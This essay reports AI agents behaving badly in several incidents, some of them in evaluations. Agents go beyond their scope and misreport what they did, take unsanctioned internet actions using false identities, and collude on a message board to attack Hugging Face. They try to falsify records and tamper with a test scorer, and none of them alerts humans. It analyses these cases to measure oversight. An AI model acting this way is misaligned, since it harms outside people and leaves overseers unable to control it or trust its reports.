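| Nothing | 18.0% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |

Mentioning a grader and saying that the request was real both made the models more cautious, and the two results differ by only one point. If models behaved well only for graders, the last row should have been the highest. However, telling a model about a grader differs from letting it work out that it is in a test, and most of these models were much smaller than the ones companies deploy as agents.

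Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences. A tester who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell which way to correct the result.

More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those in the test environment, which testers can remove, and those in the task itself. Many serious risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that companies probably don't yet give to AI systems, so a well-informed model given such a job could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details were.

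### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can still be enough for a developer to stop a release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work.

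Jain said the same model was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task gets hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement could be related to the failure, though OpenAI has not said so. If each new approach to a problem carries a 1 per cent risk of breaking a limit, an agent that tries 20 approaches on a hard task has about an 18 per cent chance of breaking one, compared with 1 per cent for an agent that gives up after the first.

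Inaccurate reporting makes human power harder to measure and to use. Suppose an agent exceeds its limits in 100 of 1,000 tasks and admits to 40 of them. A compliance rate based on its own reports would be 96 per cent, when the true rate is 90 per cent. The operator would also have no reason to intervene in the other 60 tasks.

Jain told the Wall Street Journal that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the newspaper did not name the evaluations. Without knowing the tests or their failure rates, outsiders cannot estimate OpenAI's M over the model's conduct. The decision to scrap the launch shows that OpenAI could keep the model from the public, but a company with that power can still lack reliable control over what the model does during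 a task.

### Nineteen actions in the UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in its *Incident Report* (2026). Seven models had to solve a problem on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

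AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of their test environment. The case therefore shows that this much access was enough for an agent to try to deceive strangers without being told to, but not that the public versions would do the same.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions in one of its 35 runs. These counts don't give reliable rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent trials. That agent left accounts and instructions in public for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

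This reuse is evidence that one agent influenced others, since the later agents could not have used those accounts if the first had not left them. It is weaker evidence about the later agents' aims, because they had the same challenge to solve and might have made accounts of their own.

The runs also provide little evidence about the power of instructions. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. The runs therefore show some of what agents do without a prohibition, which is only one of the two terms in the operator's M. Errors in some prompts make even that term harder to interpret, because they led agents to conclude that the challenge could not be solved within its intended limits. In other runs, agents exceeded the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge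 within them.

AISI had the power to stop the agents, and it ended every run within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI could have stopped them at any time in those three days but didn't know it needed to. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI.

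### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating AI agents' behaviour. They found that the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

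Many agents had an impossible task, since ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, hoping to trick it into passing them.

Unlike AISI, OpenAI had given an instruction that applied. The prompts told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents understood this, and one wrote in its reasoning that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". The attack therefore didn't result from a misunderstanding, and it shows that a clear instruction may not be enough. But the investigators had no comparison group of agents without the instruction, so this case lacks the term of M that the AISI runs provide. The results of the two cases can't be combined to calculate M, because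 the tasks and most of the models were different.

The warning did affect the agents, but it led them to try to hide their cheating. Many had worked out the answers to their tasks by a forbidden route within hours. They had also read a paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their records for cheating, so instead of simply submitting the answers, they spent days looking for ways to falsify those records or tamper with the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz call misanticipated reactions, except that the agents responded to the expected penalty with concealment instead of obedience.

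The share of agents that joined the attack depends heavily on whom one counts.

| Agents counted | Share that joined |
|---|---|
| All agents in the experiments (at least tens of thousands) | A few per cent at most |
| All agents on the message board (about 1,200) | About 58% |
| Agents on the board during the main phase of the attack (533) | Over 90% |

None of these figures is the probability that an agent will ignore its instructions. Agents with impossible tasks were more likely to look for another way to pass, and so to find the board. Most agents never saw an invitation to join, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to one.

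OpenAI's power over the agents' communication was also short-lived. On 6 July, OpenAI erased a similar board that earlier agents had used. New runs began the next day, and their agents were exchanging messages within 24 hours. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Because the agents lost their access, the episode does not show that they had lasting power over Hugging Face. A later wave of agents, however, rediscovered the board.

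People could not count on agents to raise the alarm either. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. These counts depend on other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which read about 1,300 long transcripts for the investigators and made mistakes. That model had also taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it misled them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

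### Influence or a common aim

Copies of one model with similar tasks may do the same thing without affecting one another. On the message board, for example, one agent set up a personal mailbox and nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. A third then inspected a mailbox, described it in its reasoning as a new convention, and made its own. Only the third case is evidence of influence, and the investigators could distinguish it from the second because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their messages.

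The attack seems to have involved both. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining during the peak hour. Ninety-seven agents mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. A common aim explains why so many agents were willing to join.

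The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent shared a way into part of Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed that it worked. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects. Most of them probably could not have joined so quickly without that information, so sharing it was a means of power even if nobody gave them an order.

Some exchanges between individual agents come closer to Dahl's definition. One agent asked the others for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. In a second case, an agent had promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, then tried to delay. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, and it appears to have gone ahead. It is uncertain what either agent would have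 done otherwise, because the first already had doubts about the email and the second might have kept its promise after the delay. Agents can also write their explanations after they have made a choice, as in the controlled debates between models.

One agent had unusual influence, though it had no formal authority or means of enforcement. It had a large allowance for continued work, took over the notes of the agent that started the board, and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. But agents also ignored requests to wait, and one refused to take part in the attack.

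The table sets out the components of power in both incidents. "Scope" lists only responses that someone observed.

| | AISI runs, agents over others | Agents over Hugging Face | Agents over one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Internet access, disabled filters, hacking skill | Internet access, hacking skill, many agents with days to work | A shared board, useful findings, long running times |
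| Means | Proposed code, messages, false identities | Intrusion, which needs no compliance | Assignments, requests, shared tools, vetoes |
| Scope | A member of the public opened suspect code in a safe environment, and later agents reused accounts | Staff had to lock agents out | What to work on, whether to risk their own runs, whether to contact outsiders |
| Respondents | Software maintainers, other members of the public, later agents | The company's staff | About 1,200 agents |

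### From an incident to a measurement

Incident reports, like most records of deployed systems, lack a baseline. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved. Wijk and colleagues could read the decisions of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but they could not reproduce them because they could not run the model.

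With that access, investigators could rerun an agent's decision to join, just as a company could rerun its purchasing agent's decision to cancel an order. They could test a human instruction in the same way. The figures below are invented.

| What the agent reads | Share of reruns in which it joins the attack |
|---|---|
| The original messages | 90% |
| Neutral messages of the same length | 10% |
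| The original messages and a reminder from the operator not to touch outside systems | 40% |

The other agents' messages would have an M of 0.80 over joining, and the operator's reminder would have an M of −0.50, which is 0.50 over staying out. This would measure human power over the agent on the same scale as its peers' power over it, for one decision. However, the investigators would have to simulate Hugging Face, and an agent that recognised the simulation might be more or less likely to join than it would be in reality. AISI has the same difficulty with its own incident, because it cannot yet say when its agents understood that the people they were contacting were real.
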